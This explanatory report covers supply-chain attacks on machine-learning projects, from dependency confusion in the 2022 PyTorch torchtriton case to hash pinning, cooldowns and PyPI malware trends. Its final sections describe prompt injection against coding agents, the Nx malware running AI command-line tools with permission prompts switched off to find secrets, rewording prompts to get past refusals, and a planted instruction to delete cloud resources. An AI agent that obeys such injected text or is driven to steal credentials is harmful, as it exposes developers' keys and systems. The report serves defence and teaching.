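# How Machine-Learning Systems Are Attacked Through the Software, Hardware and People Their Developers Depend On

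## What a machine-learning team depends on, and at which stage

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as shared code, a service, a machine or a person. The attacker alters a component elsewhere, and the victim then brings it in, usually by running a routine command. All modern software faces these attacks. Machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes largely from numbers learned from data rather than from written rules, also face some that arise from the way people train them.

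Programmers mostly use "dependency" to mean a package, a bundle of ready-made code that their program needs. A transitive dependency is a package that arrives because another package needs it, without anyone on the team choosing it. For security, it is more useful to define a dependency as anything a team relies on but does not fully control, including the cloud company's computers and the contractor who labels the images. Every dependency adds to a system's attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker could enter or influence the system.

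In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately puts harmful code into a dependency, either by writing the component or by taking over the account, machine or person behind it. A dependency can also contain an accidental flaw, which is not in itself an attack. For example, MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, had a function that unpacked certain data in a way that could run code hidden inside, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), an entry by the security company Mend.io, lists version 1.5.1 as the fix. Neither entry suggests that anyone planted the flaw.

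### A hospital team, phase by phase

Suppose five engineers and a pathologist at a hospital group are building an image classifier, a model that looks at scanned tissue slides and marks those likely to contain cancer. Their equipment can be based on that of two real projects. *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* (Angeloni, Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting 16 already trained models to the laboratory system of Gravina Hospital in Caltagirone, Italy, and running them on 11,805 routine slides. *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* (Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar deployment of a prostate-scan model at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Neither paper reports an attack, but their methods sections list what such a project consists of, often down to version numbers.

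During planning, the team mostly picks suppliers, which it will then depend on for years. Two of the suppliers in the NIH project had staff who co-wrote the paper: Nvidia, which made the server's GPUs (the graphics processors that most models train and run on), and Philips, which supplied the image archive. Switching suppliers later takes work. The NIH model, for example, came from an Nvidia training kit and had to be converted for MONAI.

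During development, a team comes to depend on software packages and on the people who label its data. At Gravina, the engineers installed WSInfer, a tool for running models on slides, and a second package, wsinfer-zoo, was installed automatically with it. This transitive dependency is important because wsinfer-zoo fetches the trained models. The engineers also rewrote several modules of a sister tool to handle their scanners' files, which is common practice and means that their copy no longer matches the published one. For *Standardizing DICOM annotation*, a project at University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein in Germany, a radiologist repeatedly checked the labelling of 20,000 X-ray images. Any model that comes from such a project depends on the radiologist's care and on nobody else using the radiologist's login.

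Training can need more computing power than a hospital owns. Some of the work for *Prostate cancer tissue mapping and stratification using DRAQ5 and Eosin fluorescent labels* ran on Hawk, a high-performance cluster that Cardiff's research computing service offers. A team that trains on a cluster like this doesn't choose the operating system, the GPU driver or the other users.

At the build and release stage, the team packages its code and trained model so that another machine can install them. The NIH group put its pipeline in a container, a software package that runs isolated from other software on the same machine. Many teams leave this step to an automated service on rented computers.

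Evaluation also has dependencies. In the first part of the NIH study, the group scored the model against one radiologist's readings, and in the second part one pathologist graded every biopsy. Few hospitals could spare more experts than that, but the measured accuracy in each part still depended on one person.

Gravina's models went into service on a hospital server with two AMD GPUs and the Ubuntu operating system. Each newly scanned slide triggers an analysis automatically, so in operation the models also depend on four scanners from two manufacturers, a storage unit from a third and laboratory software from a fourth.

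Sorted by phase and type, the invented team's dependencies look like this:

| Phase | Software | Hardware | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Shared documents, e-mail, suppliers' specifications | Staff laptops | Managers, clinicians, suppliers' advisers |
| Development | Packages and their transitive dependencies, code editor, coding assistant, code host | Workstations, slide scanners | Engineers, package maintainers, image labellers |
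| Training | Training framework, GPU driver, job scheduler, downloaded base model | Shared or rented GPU cluster | Cluster administrators, cloud company's staff |
| Build and release | Build service and its plug-ins, container base image, publishing keys | Rented build machines | Whoever can approve a release, plug-in maintainers |
| Evaluation | Scoring code, test images | Test server | The expert who sets the reference answers |
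| Deployment | Operating system, container software, link to the laboratory system | Hospital server and GPUs, storage | Hospital IT staff, suppliers' engineers |
| Operation | Image viewer, monitoring, updates to all of the above | Scanners, network, pathologists' workstations | Pathologists, IT staff, suppliers' support staff |

Downloaded models and datasets are in the software column because the team fetches them in much the same way as code. Other writers divide the subject by component. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, uses models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware, with no separate category for people. This division would leave out the hospital team's labellers and maintainers, who can change the system without breaking into anything.

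Many components belong in more than one row. The engineers install a package during development, and the same package runs in the hospital two years later. A compromise's point of entry, the phase in which it gets in, can therefore differ from its point of effect, the phase in which it does harm. An altered package that enters during development might copy the engineers' passwords immediately, or it might do nothing until the classifier is classifying patients' slides.

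### How a package gets in and what it can run

Developers install packages from public stores called package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files that year, too many for anyone to read. The registry automatically checks for some tricks, such as project names that imitate well-known ones, but its staff otherwise depend heavily on reports. They processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Even at that speed, an automated service that installs packages every few minutes can install a malicious one before staff have processed the report.

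Installing a package often does more than copy files. A Python package may come as a wheel, which is already built, or as a source distribution, which the installer has to build first. Building can run a script that the package's author wrote, with all the permissions of the user who ran the command. By default pip, Python's standard installer, runs such code and does not check for remote tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. In a July 2026 notice about a different pip flaw, archived by Openwall (2026), Python's security team describes installing source distributions from an untrusted source as "already an unsafe operation".

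The *secure installs* documentation for MLflow, a tool for tracking training runs, advises telling pip to accept only wheels. This prevents a package's build script from running, but a wheel can still install a startup file, which Python processes every time it launches, even if the program doesn't use the package. In *Idea*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, one participant suggested that installers should refuse such files, or at least warn loudly, unless someone has approved the package. Blocking startup files would still not stop the package's code from running when a program loads it.

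JavaScript's npm installer now goes further. From version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, it runs a package's install scripts only if the developer has allowed them. The change protects only developers who have upgraded.

The automated service in the build-and-release row is a build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), which tests code, builds it and publishes the result. To publish, it needs credentials, meaning passwords, keys or access tokens that let their holder act as a particular user or service. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a single pipeline may build containers, publish packages, and export and deploy models. An intruder in such a pipeline gets the credentials for all of these tasks.

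One remedy is to avoid storing long-lived keys in the pipeline. With trusted publishing, the pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives a temporary credential for that one release. More than 20% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 used this method. This avoids leaving old tokens forgotten in settings files, but it protects less against an intruder who is inside the pipeline while it runs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed malware from August 2026 that searched the memory of running build jobs for these temporary credentials.

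Teams check files with hashes and signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different string. In pip's hash-checking mode, the team keeps a list of hashes for all its packages, including indirect dependencies, and pip refuses any file that does not match. Every package has to be on the list because one unlisted package would be enough to let bad code in. The team also has to keep its own list, because an attacker who could replace a file on PyPI could also replace the hash PyPI supplies with it. For this reason, pip uses PyPI's hashes only to detect damaged downloads.

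Pinning a dependency to a version number guarantees less than pinning it to a hash. For years the owner of a PyPI project could add a new file to an old release, so a team that had pinned version 1.2 might still receive a file added after it chose that version. In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases older than two weeks (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

A digital signature also ties a file to the signer's identity. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. Hashes and signatures can thus establish that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that it was safe to use. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's government guidance on supply-chain risk,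 notes that such checks do not cover changes made before publication. A provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a file, covers part of what happened before publication.

### What training adds

A payroll system has all of these problems too. Machine learning differs first in the kind of file it produces. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. Training scripts, container images and configuration files are symbolic because somebody wrote their logic, and a reviewer can work out their behaviour by reading them or regenerating them from source. A trained artifact is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A reviewer who opened the hospital's classifier would find millions of decimals and no line that deals with cancer.

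The team therefore can't review weights the way it reviews code. It can run the model on test slides, but that only shows how the model behaves on those slides. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so if no test slide contains the trigger, the scores will look normal.

Ordinary software offers a second way to catch tampering. If a build is reproducible, anyone who rebuilds the program from the same source in the same environment should get an identical file, so a different hash is evidence that someone interfered. Training is rarely reproducible in this way, because computers round and the order of additions therefore affects the result. In Python, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits its sums among many small processors that may finish in a different order each time. Training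 can repeat this over millions of steps, each starting from the slightly different result of the last, so two runs without tampering usually end with different weights. If an attacker who controls the cluster slips a backdoor into the hospital's model, comparing its hash with that of a model retrained on a clean machine won't expose the backdoor, because the hashes would differ even without it.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reproducible builds for models, in which users assemble the model from its components and compare checksums. This is optimistic for most training, because a run across a large cluster generally will not produce an identical model twice. A small classifier may well do so if it is trained on one machine with the framework's deterministic settings switched on. Cesarano and Monperrus have a more workable suggestion, which is to split up the process. Preparing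 the data and converting the finished model to another format can give the same output every time, so ordinary hash checks work on those steps, and only the training step between them needs some other kind of assurance.

The other differences come from cost. GPUs are expensive, so teams share or rent them, and a weakness that another customer's activity exposes can affect them too. According to the Australian guidance, most hardware risks in machine learning are much like those elsewhere in computing, but AI chips' drivers (the software that operates them) and firmware (the software built into them) add to the attack surface. Labelling is also expensive. Smith and Ingram observe that this pushes most organisations towards public or commercial datasets, which they see as an opportunity for both supply-chain attacks and insiders. If the hospital group hires an outside firm to outline tumours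 on its slides, people it has never met will see patient images and decide what the model learns to identify as a tumour.

### How many packages, and how likely is a bad one

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm measured the dependencies in the software column. They mainly argue that AI systems lack four properties that would make tampering and faults traceable, and they use the measurement to show the scale. They began with the jobs an AI system needs done, such as scheduling training or storing finished models, and used a large language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. They then selected one released version of each project and checked that every job had at least one project.

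That left 48 projects. Together they declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

The stack is a composite, so the count is too high for the hospital team, which would run only a fraction of it. In other respects the count is too low, because the researchers recorded only direct dependencies for components written in C and C++, and their map of which project uses which omits links that no package manager lists, such as those to the Linux kernel and GPU drivers. The selection is also somewhat arbitrary because the researchers used a language model to draw up the candidates, though requiring a primary source should have kept out projects that nobody uses.

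The number of packages matters because each one adds to the chance of a compromise. If each of the 11,508 packages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise that year is about 11% (1 − 0.99999^11,508). The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 1 in 10,000 it is 68%, and at 1 in a million it is just over 1%.

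Packages published from the same account can be compromised together, so their risks are not independent. In August 2026 a worm (malware that spreads by itself) named ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages, with over two billion installs a month according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). According to Unit 42, the malware ran from an install script, collected credentials from the machine, and looked up every package that a stolen npm token could publish. It then added itself to each of them and released the result as a new version that still worked normally. A similar worm, Shai-Hulud, had compromised over 500 packages the year before, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

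Packages with different owners can also share a weakness. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM and Telnyx, two popular Python packages from separate projects. Both build pipelines used the security scanner Trivy through a reference whose contents could change, and PyPI attributes both compromises to that reference.

Shared control can lower the 11% chance of a compromise while making each compromise larger. Suppose the 11,508 packages fall into about 115 groups of a hundred, each group under one account, so that its members are always compromised together. If the rate for each package stays at 1 in 100,000, the chance of any compromise in a year drops to roughly 0.1%, but each compromise affects a hundred packages, so the average number of bad packages per year is unchanged. In practice the rate would rise, because an account that gives access to a hundred packages is a more valuable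 target than an account that gives access to one, and because a worm uses each theft to carry out the next.

The number of packages is therefore a poor guide to the hospital team's risk. The team would learn more from a list of the accounts and build tools that can change many packages at once. A compromised package also doesn't always reach the people who depend on it. ChainDrop's infected copies were new releases, so a team that installed only from its own list of versions and hashes, made before August, would have kept receiving the old, clean files until somebody updated the list.

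## The compromised PyTorch nightly build of December 2022

PyTorch is one of the most widely used frameworks for building and training neural networks. Its developers publish a stable version every few months and a nightly build, which a server makes from the latest code for people who want to test new features. In the last week of 2022, installing the nightly build for Linux also installed malware, although nobody had altered PyTorch's own code or broken into its servers.

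The build depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's version of a tool for writing GPU programs. PyTorch kept this package on its own index, a registry like PyPI that any project or company can run. PyTorch had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so somebody else did, and uploaded a package containing a malicious program. According to PyTorch's notice, people who installed the nightly build with pip on Linux between December 25 and December 30 got the malicious package instead of the genuine one. The developers found out at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday, December 30. Users of the stable version were not affected because it did not use torchtriton.

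The program noted the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder and the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access tokens. It also read the machine's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the first 1,000 files in the home folder, and everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It then sent all of this out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find the address behind a website's name. PyTorch called these queries encrypted, but according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos objected that the program had only scrambled the data, so anyone who had recorded the traffic could easily decode it.

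The program could only upload files smaller than 99,999 bytes, which ruled out most model weights and scanned slides but not keys and tokens. If one of the hospital team's engineers had tried the nightly build over Christmas, the attacker could have obtained a key to the shared GPU cluster. An attack that entered during development could then have affected training.

*Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*, by the cloud security company Wiz, estimates over 3,000 downloads of the malicious package, compared with about 1.5 million for PyTorch's main package in the same period. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* puts the figure at more than 2,300. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because the malicious program ran only when someone's code loaded the triton module, which PyTorch did not do by default.

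PyTorch removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a similar attack. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and give PyTorch control of the old name. Users had to uninstall the packages and clear pip's cache, where a copy might remain. These steps could not recover stolen data, so Wiz advised people to replace any keys and passwords stored on affected machines.

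The uploader then claimed to be a researcher investigating this kind of weakness, who had told Facebook about it on December 29 and had never meant to steal anyone's secrets. Some experts concluded that PyTorch had raised a false alarm, but Ducklin disagreed because the program did take people's data. The uploader also claimed to have deleted everything. Nobody verified this, and victims had to replace the same keys either way.

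### How an installer chooses between two indexes

PyTorch's notice explains the mix-up by stating that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. This is slightly wrong, and the difference affects which defences work. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, a formal proposal for changing how Python's package indexes work, describes what pip does when a user has set up more than one index:

1. It lists every file with the right package name from all the indexes.
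2. If the user has supplied a list of hashes, it drops the files that don't match.
3. It drops the files that don't suit the machine or its version of Python.
4. It picks the best match from what is left, wherever that file came from.

The best match is normally the highest version number that the other packages will accept. The fake torchtriton was version 3.0.0, according to LinuxSecurity. If the nightly build had accepted any version, pip would have chosen the fake over a version 2.0.0 on PyTorch's index, but not over a version 4.0.0. An attacker can give a fake any version number, so in practice pip will usually choose the fake on PyPI.

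This type of attack is called dependency confusion. The attacker needs only a free PyPI account and the name of a package that exists on another index but not on PyPI. They upload their own package to PyPI under that name, and the victim's installer downloads it instead of the genuine one. The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's systems or alter the genuine package.

An installer could instead search the indexes in a fixed order and stop at the first one that has the package. The Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 766* calls this "index priority" and contrasts it with pip's "version priority". The attack would have failed if pip had worked this way and searched PyTorch's index first. Stufft rejects the idea for pip, partly because Python's developers have spent more than 15 years telling users that the order of indexes doesn't matter. A wrong order would also make pip install the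 wrong package without warning.

### Birsan's demonstration

The weakness was public knowledge 22 months before the PyTorch incident. Alex Birsan, a security researcher, had read a public PayPal project's list of the packages it needed. Some were private PayPal packages that did not exist on npm's public registry, as Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts. Birsan wondered which copy an installer would choose if the private and public registries both had a package of the same name, and uploaded some to the public registry to find out.

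The uploaded code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reported that it reached several machines on Apple's internal network. The companies paid Birsan over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem. Willison (2021), summarizing Birsan's post that February, warned Python developers that pip's option for adding an extra index installs whichever version of a package is highest. PyTorch's nightly users were relying on that option in December 2022.

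Many people seem to have copied Birsan. PyPI's staff removed about 500 projects in 2020 and about 27,000 in 2021, and most of the 2021 removals were for dependency confusion, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). The timing suggests that many of the uploaders hoped for rewards of their own, though the figures do not identify them.

### Misspelled names and hijacked packages

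Dependency confusion differs from typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that looks like a popular one, such as "reqeusts" for "requests", and waits for someone to mistype it. (Attackers can also register package names that language models have invented.) In the PyTorch case, the malicious package had exactly the right name, torchtriton, so careful typing would not have helped. Most victims never typed the name at all, because torchtriton was a transitive dependency.

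The automatic check for imitated names that PyPI introduced in 2025 would probably have missed torchtriton, because the genuine package was on an index that PyPI does not run.

An attacker can also hijack a genuine package by taking over the account or build pipeline that publishes it, then release malware under the real name in the usual place. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers did this to Microsoft's package in November 2026, releasing two versions in about half an hour. LiteLLM was also hijacked in March 2026. Hijacking takes more work than registering an unused name, but it reaches everyone who already uses the package. Most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

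### What would have stopped it, and at what cost

The easiest defence was for PyTorch to register torchtriton on PyPI first, which takes minutes and would have stopped this attack completely. A company with hundreds of internal packages would have to register every name, revealing them all to outsiders, and Stufft points out that a name may already be taken or that a registry may forbid placeholders. A company also cannot reserve names it has not thought of yet. The Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 752* gives the example of Datadog, a monitoring company whose customers might expect an official add-on for a new product long before Datadog has written one.

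Users could have protected themselves by installing from a single index. pip has one option that adds an index to PyPI and another that replaces PyPI, and CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* lists switching to the second as a remedy for Birsan's attack. But PyTorch designed its index to work alongside PyPI. A team that wanted only one index would have to run its own and fill it with copies of every public package it used, taking care not to mix up public and private packages with the same name. A large company's infrastructure group could reasonably do this, but it is a lot to ask of five engineers at a hospital. The team would also get security fixes only after someone had copied them to its index.

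Pinning torchtriton to an exact version would have excluded a fake numbered 3.0.0, but the attacker could have uploaded another with the right number. Adding hashes blocks such a fake, because its hash would still be wrong. (The common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output does not provide this protection.) However, the list of hashes usually comes from a tool that chooses between indexes in the same way as pip. A list made on December 20 would have kept a developer safe, but one made on December 27 could have contained the malware's hash, and pip would then have accepted only the malicious file. The nightly build also changes every day, so its users would have needed a new list each time they updated.

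The remaining option is a waiting period, which developers call a dependency cooldown. The installer ignores any file that has been on the index for less than, say, three days, so that researchers and registry staff have time to catch malware. pip has supported cooldowns directly since version 26.1 (Larson 2026, *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns*). GitHub's update tool Dependabot now waits three days by default before it proposes a new version, according to SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security*.

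A three-day wait would not have been enough for torchtriton. If the fake went up on December 25, the wait would have ended on December 28, and people who installed on the 29th would still have received it. A week would have been enough. Three days would probably be much more effective against recent hijackings such as the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases of March 2026, which PyPI blocked in under four hours. But a wait applied to every package would also have held back the nightly build itself, which people install to get the latest code.

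Waiting also delays security fixes, and the announcement of a fix may have told attackers where to look. If the hospital team had waited a week to install the repaired version of MONAI, it would have run the flawed unpacking function for a week longer. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. This helps only if someone has listed the flaw in a database that the tool reads; otherwise, the fix is delayed like any ordinary release. Waiting also works partly because other people install new releases sooner and report problems. PyPI received 13 reports about the LiteLLM malware from users. If everyone waited, the researchers who scan new uploads would have to detect more of the malware themselves.

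Stufft's main complaint is that all of these defences require somebody to take precautions. Under *PEP 708*, pip would stop with an error whenever it found the same name on two remote indexes, unless the indexes declared that both copies belonged to one project or the user had said which index to use. Had this rule been in place in December 2022, people installing the nightly build would have seen an error message instead of having their keys stolen. An attacker could still have blocked installations by registering the name, but that is a much smaller harm. Python's developers accepted the proposal provisionally, on the condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implement it.

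### Malicious packages on PyPI in 2026

Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026), from November, reports that the amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed had risen 60% in a year, according to Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. In an earlier count, the security company ReversingLabs detected fewer cases on PyPI in 2025 than in 2024, 891 compared with 1,575, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Both may be right, since they cover different periods and ReversingLabs can count only what its own tools detect.

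PyPI processed a little over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and a 60% increase would bring that to about 3,200. In April 2026 it was gaining 700 to 800 new projects a day, or about 270,000 a year. If each report concerned a different new project, a little over 1% of new projects would be malicious. The true share could be lower, because several people may report the same package, or higher, because some malware goes unreported. The chance that a particular installation is malicious is far smaller, because most installations are of well-known packages.

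PyPI has added several protections since 2022. It has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, and that year it added a button for reporting malware. Reports from trusted users can now trigger an automatic quarantine, which is how PyPI blocked the Telnyx release. The July 2026 ban on adding files to old releases disrupted few projects. Of the 15,000 most popular, PyPI found only 56 that had added support for the latest Python version to a release more than two weeks old. Since November, project pages have had a security tab that warns when a project's provenance attestations change or disappear, as PyPI (2026) announced.

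Faster quarantine would probably have shortened the five days that the malicious torchtriton package was on PyPI. The other changes would have made little difference, because the attacker used their own account to publish a new project, which had no earlier attestations whose absence could be noticed. Anyone can still register an unclaimed name on PyPI, including one that a company uses only on its private index.

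## Coding assistants and agents as development tools

In the PyTorch case, developers themselves ran the command that installed the malware. Many developers now let a coding agent run such commands. A coding assistant suggests code while a programmer types. An agent, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q Developer, also opens files, runs commands, installs packages and edits the project, with a language model choosing each step.

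A coding agent comes as a package or an editor extension, so an attacker can tamper with it before it reaches the developer, as with any other tool. Its behaviour also depends on what it reads while it works. A compiler ignores a comment that says "delete the test folder", but an agent may obey it, because its model receives the comment and the developer's request as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions. Security researchers call planting such text "prompt injection". The agent usually runs under the developer's account, so a successful injection can reach every file and key that the developer can.

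Suppose one of the hospital team's engineers asks an agent why slides from one scanner won't load. The agent might look at the public issue page of the package that reads the slides, where anyone can post. An attacker could post a comment there that steers the agent, which has access to the engineer's SSH keys, without altering a package or stealing a password.

Embrace The Red's blog post *Amazon Q Developer* describes how a prompt injection could make Amazon's agent send API keys to an outside server inside DNS lookups, the channel that the torchtriton malware used. Amazon fixed the flaw. A later AWS bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), reports that harmless-looking commands for searching and printing text could run on a malicious file without the developer's confirmation.

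### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account of the attack, puts its installs at about 6 million a week. The project's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces, gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

1. On August 21, the Nx team added an automated check on the titles of pull requests, which are changes that people propose to the code. The check pasted each title into a command, so any command hidden in a title would run too. Somebody pointed this out on X about six hours later.
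2. On August 22, the team removed the check from the main branch of the code. Older branches still contained it.
3. On August 24, an attacker opened a pull request, apparently against an old branch, with a command in its title. The command ran with permission to change the repository. It started the publishing pipeline with altered code, which sent Nx's npm token to the attacker.
4. On August 26, at 6:32 pm, the attacker began using the token to publish malicious versions. Users reported them at 8:30, a team member saw the report at 9:58, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44. Two related packages stayed up until the next morning.

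The malicious versions ran a script when installed. It collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could download them. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. An Nx extension for the editor VS Code fetched the latest version of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the script.

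The script also checked the machine for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) calls the attack one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to use AI tools in this way.

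The AI step usually failed. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had an AI command-line tool, and that the tools led to a successful theft of data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default limit to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found AI tools on fewer machines (33%) but a similar success rate. The script tried to use a tool on 366 systems, and 95 of them produced the list.

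Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files it recovered from this step, compared with over 2,000 in the whole leak, so the attacker stole most of the secrets with ordinary code. Refusals are a weak defence, because an attacker can discard a wording that fails. This attacker tried three wordings in about two hours, including one that described the job as authorized penetration testing and seems to have caused more refusals. The agents of 2025 were also much less capable than today's, and a current one that complied would probably search better.

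More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly, according to Wiz. This is a much better measure of the harm than the 6 million weekly installs, most of which were of clean versions. It excludes people whose machines ran the script but uploaded nothing. On August 28 the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

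GitHub had taken down the first batch of leaked files by then, but almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked more than 24 hours later. Cancelling the tokens at the same time would probably have prevented much of the second leak. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to reach systems far beyond the original package. In a case Google Cloud describes, attackers went from a compromised npm package to full administrator rights over a victim's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours.

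Nx has since replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, and a person must now approve each release with two-factor authentication. Before the attack, the team was already attaching provenance attestations to its recent releases. The malicious versions had none, which helped the team work out that they had not come from its pipeline. But npm installs packages without attestations, so their absence did not stop users from installing the malicious versions.

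### Tampering that passes through the official pipeline

A month earlier, an attacker got a harmful instruction into an official Amazon release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build settings had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public repository. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the attacker added the code on July 13 and that Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on July 17.

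The added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool whenever a developer launched the extension, and give it an instruction in English. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the instruction was to "clean" the system by deleting local files, along with storage, rented servers and user accounts in the developer's Amazon cloud. A syntax error stopped the code from running. Amazon replaced the token, withdrew the affected version and released one without the code. It says no customers lost data.

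The extension's total of over a million downloads covers its whole history, and there are no confirmed victims. The attacker said the aim was to expose weak security. The typing mistake may have been deliberate, but the release process would also have delivered a working version.

Nx's attacker published the malicious packages from outside the project's pipeline, and their missing attestations revealed the tampering. Amazon's own pipeline built and released the tampered extension, so a hash or signature would have matched, and an attestation would have correctly recorded Amazon's repository as the code's source. Only someone who read the change before release could have caught it.

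The newest package worms combine both approaches. In October 2026 a worm related to Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop, which spread through stolen npm tokens, reached tensorlake, a package for using an AI company's cloud services. *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that someone added malicious files to the main branch under a maintainer's name, and that the project's release process published them a day later. The worm also generates provenance attestations when it republishes a victim's other packages, so a check that only looks for missing attestations could let these packages through, even though it would have flagged the Nx versions.

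The worm steals the settings of Claude, Cursor and other AI coding tools, which can contain keys to the services they connect to. It also writes settings files into any repository it can reach, so that it runs again when someone opens the project in Claude Code or VS Code. Uninstalling the package doesn't remove these files, and a colleague who downloads the repository gets them too.

Recovery is also risky, because the malware repeatedly checks whether a stolen GitHub token still works and, if the victim has revoked it, runs further code that probably destroys data. Victims of this worm should therefore disconnect the infected machine before revoking the token from a different one, whereas victims of the Nx attack needed to revoke their tokens as fast as possible.

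### Package names that models invent

A coding model can also send a developer to a malicious package even if no one has tampered with the model. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a malicious package under such a name. This resembles typosquatting, except that the model, not the developer, gets the name wrong. In an early test, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting "huggingface-cli" and published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Automated systems also download new packages, so the figure doesn't measure how many people followed a model's advice.

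*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured the problem across 16 models. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers collected install commands and asked the model. They compared the package names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

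Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Together they produced 205,474 different nonexistent names. An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it recurs, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating a few queries.

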